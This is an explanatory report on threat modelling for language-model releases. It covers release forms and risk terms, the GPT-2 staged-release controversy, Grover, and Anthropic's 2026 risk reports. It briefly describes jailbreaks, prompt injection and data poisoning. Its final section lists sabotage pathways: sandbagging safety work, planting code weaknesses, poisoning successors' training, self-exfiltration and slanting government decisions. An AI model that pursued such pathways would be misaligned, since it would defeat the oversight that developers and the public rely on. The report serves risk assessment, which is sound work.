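# Threat Models for Releasing Powerful Language Models, and How to Publish Them

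## What a threat model for a model release is

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm with a system, by what steps, and what would prevent it. Microsoft engineers wrote about threats to the company's products in 1999, and threat modelling has since become an ordinary part of designing secure software. Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write prose and code, and they can now carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers also use threat models to decide whether people outside the company should have a new model, and on what terms. Critics of OpenAI's partial release of GPT-2 in 2019 complained that the company had named dangers without showing such an analysis.

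### The four questions of computer security

Much of today's threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. Shostack is a security consultant who previously led the design of a threat modelling tool at Microsoft. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of each question.

The first question is "What are we working on?", which a team usually answers by sketching how data moves through the system. Shostack advises limiting the answer to the part the team is changing now. The team can act on what it finds there, whereas analysing the whole product tends to reopen finished work.

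The next question, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately loose so that people can contribute without first agreeing on what counts as a threat. Teams that want more structure can use STRIDE, a mnemonic for common kinds of threat, or a kill chain, which breaks an attack into steps.

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" in four ways. It can mitigate a risk by adding a control, eliminate it by removing the feature, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Shostack gives the example of a service that collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up and never looks at them again. Protecting the pictures takes work and brings no benefit, so it makes sense to stop collecting them.

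"Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that someone had filed the bugs. Shostack now also uses the question to ask whether the work was effective and worth the effort. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, sets the standard at "good enough" and puts continuous refinement ahead of a single delivery.

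Shostack likens threat modeling to measuring twice before cutting, because problems found late are more expensive to fix. The comparison fits some model releases better than it fits most software. A software company can usually ship a correction, but a developer can't take back a model after putting it on the internet for anyone to download.

### Attacks on a model, and harm done with one

People use "threat model" for two different analyses of language models. One concerns attacks on the model or the product around it. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) lists eight threats for companies that build a language model into their systems. They include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and poisoned training data, which can make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. These attacks can harm the company that runs the product or its customers.

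This report is about the other analysis, which covers the harm that people could do with a model that works as its developer built it, or that the model itself could do, once outsiders have it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical difference between the two. A security patch for ordinary software protects whoever installs it. But if someone jailbreaks a model (gets it to answer requests it would normally refuse) and learns how to make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model. The attacker has no reason to install the fix, and other people don't protect the victims by updating their own copies.

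Theft involves both kinds of analysis. Stealing a model is an attack on the developer, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stolen model would pose risks similar to those of a model anyone can download. The thief could remove the safeguards and would face none of the commercial or legal pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. If a model stays on the developer's servers, its release threat model therefore has to include the chance of theft, while plans for guarding the servers belong in a security plan.

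Harm done *by* a model may involve no human attacker. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts among its severe risks an AI system that people inside a company rely on heavily and that sabotages the training or safety testing of its successors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat" implies somebody who threatens. The objection is fair, but most developers keep the older term, and this report uses "threat model" whether or not there is a human attacker.

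### Forms of release

A release is any step that lets people outside the development team use a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and most later accounts are variations on that scale. For a threat model, the useful way to divide the scale is by what the developer can still do after something goes wrong.

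| Form | Who has the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Restrict it, change it or switch it off |
| Selected partners | Companies, researchers or agencies that the developer has vetted | All of the above, and withdraw access from a known user |
| Hosted access | Anyone with an account, through an app or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests) | Change filters, watch for misuse, close accounts, shut the service down |
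| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Publish a newer version and ask hosting sites to remove copies |

Internal use is not a release, though it can still lead to the sabotage that worries Anthropic.

A developer can release one model in two forms at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes them as the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards in Mythos. Fable 5 passes requests on some topics to a weaker model, which Anthropic says happens in under 5 percent of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that the split continued, with Fable 5.1 generally available and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted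 partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A threat model for the public version has to account for anonymous strangers. For the partner version, the main worries are a dishonest employee at a partner or a partner with poor security.

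The sharpest change comes at the last row of the table. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, marks it as the point where a developer loses the ability to update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Users can also retrain an open-weight model on examples of their own choosing, a process called fine-tuning, and so remove its refusals. The move goes in one direction only, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress: a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Takedowns by hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face do put obstacles in the way of casual misusers, Bengio and colleagues observe, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. (Many people call such models "open source". Strictly, most are only open-weight, because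 the developer keeps back the training data and code.)

In 2019, "staged release" meant publishing successively larger versions of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 over nine months. Today it more often means giving successively larger groups of users access to the same model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a staged release in which the developer first offers a model through an API, looks for dangerous behaviour, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that little systemic risk remains.

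The meanings differ in what a developer can learn and what it can take back. If it publishes progressively larger models, it can't take any of them back, and months without trouble from a small model are weak evidence about a larger one that can do things the small one can't. If it gives access to more users in stages, it can observe the same model it plans to release widely, and it can stop the rollout. But it chose those early users, and they may behave better than the public will.

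### Baseline, uplift, marginal risk, safeguard and residual risk

An invented case shows how these terms fit together. A small criminal group wants to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

The baseline is what the group could do without the new model. It depends on the members' skills, the hacking tools they can buy and the AI models already on the market. Uplift is the improvement the new model brings. For example, the group might find a way into the network in two days instead of three weeks. Researchers can measure uplift by giving the same task to people with and without the model.

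Suppose the group has a 10 percent chance of success within a year at the baseline, and a 16 percent chance with the new model and no restrictions. For a given amount of damage, the marginal risk of the release is the difference, 6 percentage points. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits the harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. If the filter lowers the group's chance to 12 percent, the residual risk is 12 percent, of which 10 points were already there at the baseline and 2 come from the release.

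The estimate also depends on the form of release. With open weights, the group can run the model without the filter, and the group's chance may rise back towards 16 percent.

A model can have low marginal risk because it is safe or because the baseline is already dangerous, so a reader who sees only the marginal risk cannot tell how large the total risk has become. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk relative to existing models and other technologies. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" more narrowly, for the argument that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems pose regardless. The company has committed to acknowledging when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if its own contribution is small.

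### How it differs from other safety documents

A capability test measures what a model can do. Axios reported that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. The result is alarming, but it doesn't establish most of what a threat model needs, such as who would have access to Mythos, whether they could have written or bought the exploit anyway, how many machines still lack the patch, and what the attacker would do once inside. Zhang finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit or vague, which makes test results hard to interpret or compare. He also cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it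 is safe.

A safety framework is a standing policy that a developer writes before it knows what the next model can do. Many are based on if-then commitments, in which the developer applies stronger safeguards or halts if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. This threshold specifies an actor and a harm, but the baseline, the likelihood and the steps from actor to harm still need separate analysis.

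A system card accompanies a particular model and gives its test results, limits and safeguards. A risk report covers multiple models. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering every model it has deployed publicly and some that it uses only internally, with a judgement on whether the benefits justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that both documents describe threat models, test results and safeguards, but that the risk report adds an assessment of overall risk. The threat model is a line of reasoning that can appear in either document, though a long system card full of test scores may contain very little of it.

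### The parts of a release threat model

The four questions of computer security also apply to a model release, but they need more detail when the people at risk are outsiders and the decision may be permanent. A release threat model has seven parts.

1. Scope. The developer names the model version, the form of release and the harms under study, and gives reasons for what it leaves out.

2. Actors. For each harm, the developer describes who might attempt it, by skill, money, time and organisation. Where no person intends the harm, it describes the model's own behaviour and the setting in which that behaviour becomes dangerous.

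3. Scenarios. These are the steps from access to harm, in order. Meta, for example, starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal pathways that could lead to them. The reviewers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) wanted more from the company, namely the individual steps of each pathway, because a pathway without steps gives nobody a particular claim to check.

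4. Added risk. The developer compares each actor's prospects with the model to the baseline. For cyber attacks, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends including how feasible the misuse is in the real world and what it would cost.

5. Safeguards. The developer sets out which step each measure blocks, how an attacker might get round it, and whether it survives the chosen form of release. Some safeguards lie outside the model altogether, such as the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

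6. Decision rule. The developer fixes its risk tolerance, the highest combination of probability and severity of harm that it will accept, and what it will do if the residual risk is higher: add safeguards, choose a narrower form of release, or hold the model back. It should do this before the test results arrive, when there is less temptation to fit the rule to the launch date.

7. Uncertainties. The developer lists the estimates that rest on thin evidence, the findings that would reverse its decision, and the events that should send it back to the analysis, such as a new attack technique or a rival's release that shifts the baseline.

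## The GPT-2 release and the complaint that OpenAI asked for trust

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in a similar style for several paragraphs, most famously in a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It was weak by present standards. OpenAI's announcement post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reports that a good sample took a few tries and that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water.

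### What OpenAI withheld, and for how long

OpenAI withheld the full trained model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It said people could misuse the full model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake content on social media, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months.

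In May OpenAI named the policy "staged release". The purpose was to give people time to study the models, discuss their effects and see what happened after each release.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
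| August | 774 million | First version of a report on misuse and release, and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a detector for GPT-2 text |

Some of OpenAI's reasoning came out only later, in Shevlane's doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior OpenAI employee told him that colleagues had tried the model during 2018, and that some people had urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. The worry grew as the model improved. Staff also had motives that depended less on what GPT-2 could do. Before much more capable models arrived, they wanted to break the habit of publishing everything, and they expected Google, which was working on something similar, to publish as usual.

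This mixture of motives explains part of the quarrel that followed. It can make sense to withhold even a nearly harmless model to set a norm, but a lab that withholds a model because it is dangerous needs evidence for that claim. OpenAI gave both reasons in the same few paragraphs. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI's representatives later explained that they were more concerned about AI text generators in general than about GPT-2. By then, newspapers had already warned their readers of a robot apocalypse.

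### A list of dangers without an assessment

The most important complaint for threat modelling came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment", and that outsiders could neither study those risks nor look for ways to reduce them. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model.

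The list named harms but not who would attempt them or how they would use GPT-2. It included no estimate of what a propagandist would save by using the model instead of paying people to write, and no reason to think the smallest version was safe while the largest was not. A machine learning researcher made a related complaint in a blog post that Zeus News carried. He had trained neural networks to fabricate product reviews in 2015 and agreed that such technology had risks. He wanted serious attention to "the actual threats posed by this technology" and thought OpenAI had mixed publicity with a shallow discussion of dangers.

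Because people had no analysis to examine, they tended to judge the decision by their opinion of OpenAI. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern who defended the decision, was open about this. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he asked how anyone could know that the laboratory's main motive wasn't influence and money, and answered that nobody could: "We have to take OpenAI at their word". Lowe knew many of the people involved and so didn't find this hard, but most of his readers didn't know them.

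In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, security researchers at the company Endgame also advised giving researchers the benefit of the doubt when they release or withhold their work, since they may have reasons they haven't made public. But the Endgame researchers also proposed that anyone who feared their own model should be able to submit it for review, and that if the reviewers agreed it was dangerous, someone should publish a report with a plan for reducing the danger.

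AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, made the plainest request for a threat model. It supported holding GPT-2 back for a proper review. Packt Hub reported that it also wrote that people should lock up truly dangerous AI only "after we verify that it's a threat and scope out that threat".

OpenAI evidently could have said more about misuse than it did in its announcement. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish his copy unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him the next day. Leahy told Shevlane that Clark went into more detail than the announcement had, for example about Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy thought release was more harmful than he had before, but still not harmful enough to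 stop him. He gave up the plan after a researcher at another institute argued that he would be weakening a norm of caution that later, more dangerous systems would need. A few historical examples seem to have moved a hostile reader and would have helped an attacker very little, so OpenAI had little reason to leave them out of the announcement.

### The comparison with responsible disclosure

OpenAI had described its decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, waits while the company prepares a fix, and then publishes. EFF argued that none of this applied to GPT-2. There was no vendor to warn, because the weakness lay in how people read and trust text. OpenAI had set no date for full publication. And waiting would not reduce the danger, because powerful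 institutions would reproduce the work in the meantime while the public learned little about it.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2, compared an unannounced release to a zero-day attack, in which a flaw becomes public before anyone can prepare for it. He wrote that people had warned about text generators for some time, but few took the warnings seriously until they could see one working.

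A delay helps only if somebody uses it, and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, asked better questions about this than either side. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary company. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley conceded that the analogy was inexact and asked how much notice defenders would need, and whether a few organisations could put the defences in place. They also wanted developers to "model potential threats" and consider what resources someone would need to misuse the work. In a survey of 20 researchers, some thought openness was the best norm in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups.

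OpenAI's move to a staged release met part of EFF's objection, because the public could see a sequence of steps and the full model came out after nine months. The lack of a vendor remained a problem, since no company could issue a patch that made readers harder to fool.

### Journalists before researchers

OpenAI gave a few journalists access to the full model before the announcement, under an embargo. The Next Web quoted Matt Gardner, a language researcher, who wrote that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. EFF thought this made it hard to tell how advanced or frightening GPT-2 was, because the people best able to judge could not test it. It asked OpenAI to give academics the full model.

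The dispute was partly about status, but it also affected who could study GPT-2. OpenAI eventually made agreements with four research groups. Researchers at Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas studied detection. Other researchers had to wait for the public releases, which gave some of them a reason to undo the restriction by building their own models. According to Shevlane, researchers at the University of Washington asked for access but were offered terms too restrictive for the work they had planned, so they built a comparable model themselves. The graduate students at Brown University who later published a copy of GPT-2 had also started out wanting to study the original.

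In his public reply to the critics, Clark asked how anyone can assess the risk of a system whose abilities they can discover only by testing, and who should do it. This is a real difficulty, because a developer can't complete a threat model before anyone has tested the system. But OpenAI could have had more people test it under contract from the beginning, as even some of its supporters suggested.

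### How easily others could copy it

Many researchers saw little point in withholding a model that others could rebuild. Howard estimated that training it in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, and that renting ten servers with eight each would cost around $50,000. Trial and error might double that. A team willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and do it for about $20,000.

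OpenAI had anticipated the objection. In its announcement, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to gain time for discussion. When it released the 774-million-parameter version in August, OpenAI disclosed that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month the Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that users could steer more easily.

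Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed public access to a comparable model by four to seven months, longer than the sceptics predicted but too short for a lasting restriction. Hugging Face, AI21 and NVIDIA cooperated by holding back large models of their own. But Google's cloud computing service gave free computing to several people copying GPT-2, apparently because their projects advertised its chips. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth of computing, though Gokaslan thought a frugal, patient person could have copied the model for under $10,000.

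Whether these prices made withholding worthwhile depends on whom OpenAI wanted to stop. Howard expected the worst misuse to come from a foreign power, which could easily afford $100,000. On that view, withholding the model mainly kept it from small organisations that might have helped with defence. The Endgame researchers agreed that states could reproduce GPT-2, but they still didn't want every unskilled hacker to have it. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different threat actors. Readers couldn't tell from OpenAI's February post which actors OpenAI had in mind.

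### The effect on open research

Language researchers at the time usually published their models along with their papers. EFF feared that if a respected laboratory unilaterally stopped doing this, private companies would treat it as permission to publish less. Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, agreed in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that open models let researchers build on earlier work and check extraordinary claims, and show the public what the technology can do.

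Hugh Zhang's argument relied on a distinction between destructive and deceptive technologies. Society has to restrict access to materials for nuclear weapons, he argued, because knowing about fallout protects nobody from it. But a deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know it exists. Stalin's doctored photographs worked because the public trusted photographs, while Photoshop has done comparatively little damage because everyone has heard of it. If OpenAI still thought a delay was necessary, Zhang wanted it to commit to a release date.

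Eric Zelikman, a student at Stanford University, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He was most worried about astroturfing, the manufacture of false grassroots support. In 2017 someone had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) with fake comments against net neutrality, and their near-identical wording exposed the campaign. Having people write varied comments is slow and expensive, but a model such as GPT-2 could produce short, varied and plausible ones in bulk. Awareness helps less than it does with Photoshop, because readers who know that some comments are fake still can't tell which ones, and may stop believing any of them. Zelikman thought that requiring people to verify their identity would cost the internet its anonymity, and that trusting only known contacts would strengthen echo chambers.

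He also conceded that someone would probably copy the model within months, and that the corporations and governments with the most to gain from it could easily pay for their own. He argued for waiting in order to give lawmakers time to respond and to practise making such decisions while the stakes were low. Lowe defended OpenAI on similar grounds and suggested a safety checklist for researchers to complete before a release. Howard set out both sides and wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

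EFF's fear gained some support over the following year or so, when Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook each held back some models on grounds of risk. Because they did so quietly, outsiders had even less reasoning to examine than OpenAI had given them. The two camps disagreed about whether holding models back was a loss or a sensible precaution.

### AI Village's three scenarios

AI Village went further than OpenAI's list by describing particular operations. Packt Hub's account gives three of them.

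The first scenario concerned the fake FCC comments, which investigators had found by searching for repeated word patterns. AI Village argued that this method would have failed if GPT-2 had written the comments. The scenario is short but complete, since it has a known type of attacker, a past case and a defence that the model would defeat.

Another scenario concerned bots that spread disinformation written by people. Such a bot logs in, likes a post and logs out so that the next bot can log in. Real users scroll and linger, so a platform can spot the bots from login times, locations and activity. A text generator doesn't change this behaviour, and the scenario is useful mainly because this defence would still work against better-written fakes.

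AI Village also considered spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a fraudulent message to its victim. In 2016, two data scientists showed that a neural network called SNAP_R could write such messages on Twitter. GPT-2 might write them better, but attackers already had a tool for this, so what matters is how much GPT-2 improves on SNAP_R. AI Village did not estimate that improvement.

### Grover, a threat model with an experiment

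The University of Washington team published a much fuller analysis in May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). The paper applied threat modelling to a single harm, text-only news articles that contain deliberate falsehoods. In its model, the adversary's motive is either advertising revenue or propaganda. Either way, the adversary has to produce stories that serve that purpose and look real both to readers and to whoever is checking them.

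The checker, called the verifier, has plenty of genuine news but few fakes from any one adversary. This reflects the position of a platform, which can learn from the stories a blocked account published but has nothing to learn from when an account is new.

GPT-2 was a poor tool for such an adversary because it was hard to make it stick to a chosen message. The team therefore built Grover, a model that writes an article to fit a given headline, date, author and website. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as GPT-2. They asked paid workers to rate articles for trustworthiness on a scale up to 3. Human-written propaganda scored 2.19 on average, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42. For ordinary news, the workers still preferred articles written by people.

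The researchers trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested it on an equal mix of the two, so guessing would be right half the time. A version of Grover adapted for detection reached 92 percent accuracy, while the best of the other detectors reached 73 percent. The researchers concluded that publishing a strong generator would help defenders, who could turn it into a strong detector.

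The result was encouraging, but it fell well short of a working defence. The detector began as an earlier snapshot of the same model that wrote the articles, and a platform wouldn't have that advantage against an adversary with a private model. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, later reported in The Gradient that Grover also recognised 96 percent of GPT-2's articles without having trained on any, which partly answers that objection. A larger problem is that most news articles aren't machine-written. Suppose a platform checks a million articles, of which machines wrote 10,000, and the detector is right 92 percent of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,200 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flags 79,200 human-written ones, so about nine flags in ten are mistakes. OpenAI thought a detector in actual use would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

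Zellers used the analysis to argue for release. He wrote that adversaries would still need a lot of human labour to direct Grover, and that a serious adversary could train a larger model, because the biggest Grover model had cost only about $35,000. He also argued that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build defences. His team published the smaller generators and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking who they were. He admitted that the checks were slow and that his team had made up the rules alone.

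The $35,000 figure supports an argument about the baseline, meaning what an adversary could do without the release. The argument works only for an adversary with the money and technical staff, so the figure is weak evidence about a lone troublemaker. Shevlane also doubts that researchers' access to a model always helps defence more than attack. A detector prevents harm only if websites run it and their users accept the results, and future models might imitate human writing too closely for any detector to work. Even so, critics could dispute specific premises in the case for releasing Grover, while OpenAI's February announcement gave them very few to dispute.

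### OpenAI's later answers

OpenAI published a fuller account in August 2019 and updated it in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorted malicious actors into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, driven by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was moderately skilled programmers who might build a product such as a spam tool. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced groups with long-term aims, often working for states.

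OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, though it had declined by mid-May. They found no clear sign that anyone was sharing malicious code, and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. This was real evidence about the two lower tiers, and it supported the conclusion that the threat was less immediate than OpenAI had first thought.

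The absence of visible misuse was much weaker evidence about the top tier of actors. Solaiman and colleagues judged these groups the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, and also the hardest to observe. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out such misuse and that OpenAI couldn't devote significant resources to fighting it. Their better argument for release was that withholding the model would not stop these groups, because a motivated group could replicate the results.

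The partners' research bore more directly on the choice between model sizes. Cornell's researchers asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. When OpenAI released the full model, it said the small increase over the 774-million version had made it more inclined to do so. A release threat model needs this kind of reasoning about how much risk each larger model adds. But OpenAI had also feared that GPT-2 would make it easy to produce deceptive text in bulk, and a credibility score doesn't measure how many hours of human editing each convincing article takes.

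Other findings supported caution. The Middlebury group retrained GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremists could adapt it. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, too low a rate to rely on the detector alone. Publishing the detector would also help adversaries evade it. OpenAI released the full model anyway and explained why, so readers could see the evidence on both sides.

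This answered much of EFF's complaint about the missing assessment, though six months late. It was too late to address the complaint about journalists, and four partnerships did little for the research field as a whole. On replication, OpenAI largely agreed with its critics. One of Shevlane's interviewees recalled a colleague warning in April 2019 that OpenAI had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. That suggests the February list was short partly because OpenAI hadn't yet done the work. OpenAI would have been more persuasive if it had admitted this in its threat model.

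*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, bases its discussion of misuse on traditional security practice, which is to identify threats and their potential impacts, assess how likely they are, and treat risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. It covers possible misuses, threat actors and outside incentives. Its list of misuses is longer than the one for GPT-2 and adds abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and the false stories that con artists use to win a victim's confidence. The paper explains that many of these activities depend on people who can write well enough, so a model that writes well removes a bottleneck.

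OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, which made mistakes in the analysis easier to correct but did little to show how much the model would help people who misused it. In 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* still listed as open questions whether to worry more about spammers or states, and how much money and skill misuse would take compared with other ways of achieving the same ends.

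## Choosing which harms, model versions and forms of release to cover

A developer can't examine every way a language model might hurt someone, so it first has to choose the harms, versions of the model, time period and form of release that its conclusion will cover. These choices can settle the result before anyone runs a test. If a developer leaves out hacking, for example, it can't conclude that a model's hacking ability makes it too dangerous to release. Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 show how one company made these choices and how they changed within six months.

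### Which harms to include

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, which the company describes as the most severe harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and legal requirements in separate documents. Because the list is short, the report can treat each threat model in depth, with a section on the danger, the models concerned, what they can do, the measures against the danger and an overall rating.

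The February report has four threat models. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers the same four in three sections because it combines both kinds of weapon in one section.

| Threat model | What it covers | February rating | What changed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | A model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with its decisions, and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible | Rating rose to low; honest mistakes left out |
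| Automated research and development | Models speed up technical progress so much that the balance of power shifts, or that models with dangerous goals can do great harm | Very low | Rating rose to low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain such weapons | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic corrected February's rating to low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups, perhaps with experts, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Threshold reworded around replacing scarce human experts |

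Press accounts of the August report disagree about how many threat models it covers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) describes two, one for catastrophes such as biological weapons and one for "smaller hazards". The second covers sabotage, though Anthropic considers sabotage nearly as serious as the catastrophes it could lead to. A guide for security professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists four and reports that two got worse, misalignment and known weapons. It says the risk from automated research stayed at low, but the table in February's report rated that risk very low, so three of the four got worse.

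Anthropic had a different reason each time. It raised the misalignment rating after its models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. On automated research, the reason was that it had lost confidence in its measurements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic made the correction on known weapons after an eleven-month gap was discovered in its biological filters.

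The ratings are hard to compare with anything outside the reports. Anthropic does specify the size of the harm for sabotage, where it gives priority to versions that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. It also rates its own added risk separately from the risk the world would face if every developer behaved as it does. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Without strict definitions, readers can tell that Anthropic is more worried than in February, but not whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

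Cyber attacks are missing from the list. thezvi understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to leave them out "even now". The omission is harder to defend since August, when cybersecurity incidents changed the rating of a different threat model. By contrast, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model that month because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

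### Misuse by people and harm from the model itself

The two weapons threat models concern people who misuse a model. Release directly affects this risk because each new group of users may include someone who wants a weapon. The analysis has to cover who might misuse the model, what they already know and whether the model will help them.

The risk of sabotage depends more on the job the model is given. In February Anthropic wrote that serious sabotage is very unlikely at one extreme, where models can't reliably finish complex technical tasks and people check and rework everything they produce. At the other extreme, models routinely carry out important technical work with very little oversight, as a senior engineer might. Anthropic considers serious sabotage "highly plausible" in that case, with the probability depending on whether the models have dangerous goals and how closely people watch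 them. A model can therefore be more dangerous inside the company that built it than in a public chat app, even though far more people use the app.

Automated research carries risks of both misuse and misalignment. An authoritarian government could use a lead in AI to gain a lasting advantage in war and surveillance. Models doing most of the research could also pursue dangerous goals of their own.

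Anthropic divides sabotage into eight pathways. A model could quietly put less effort into safety research, or undermine particular safety projects. It could hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or poison that later model's training data. It could copy itself to an outside server, or keep an unauthorised copy running on Anthropic's own machines. Outside the company, it could sabotage research at another AI developer, or interfere with decisions in a major government.

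For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the misbehaviour would be. To influence a government, a model would have to slant what officials read across a great many conversations without any one of them looking strange, which takes frequent action of moderate difficulty. A model escaping to an outside server would first take a few highly suspicious actions, then face the harder task of buying or stealing computing power. Anthropic thought this task was near or beyond the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February.

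The escape pathway is another reason a developer can't analyse misuse and the model's own behaviour entirely separately. Even if an escaped model achieved nothing by itself, criminals might steal it from an outside server with weaker security than Anthropic's. They would then have a copy without the company's filters, and the weapons threat models would need revising.

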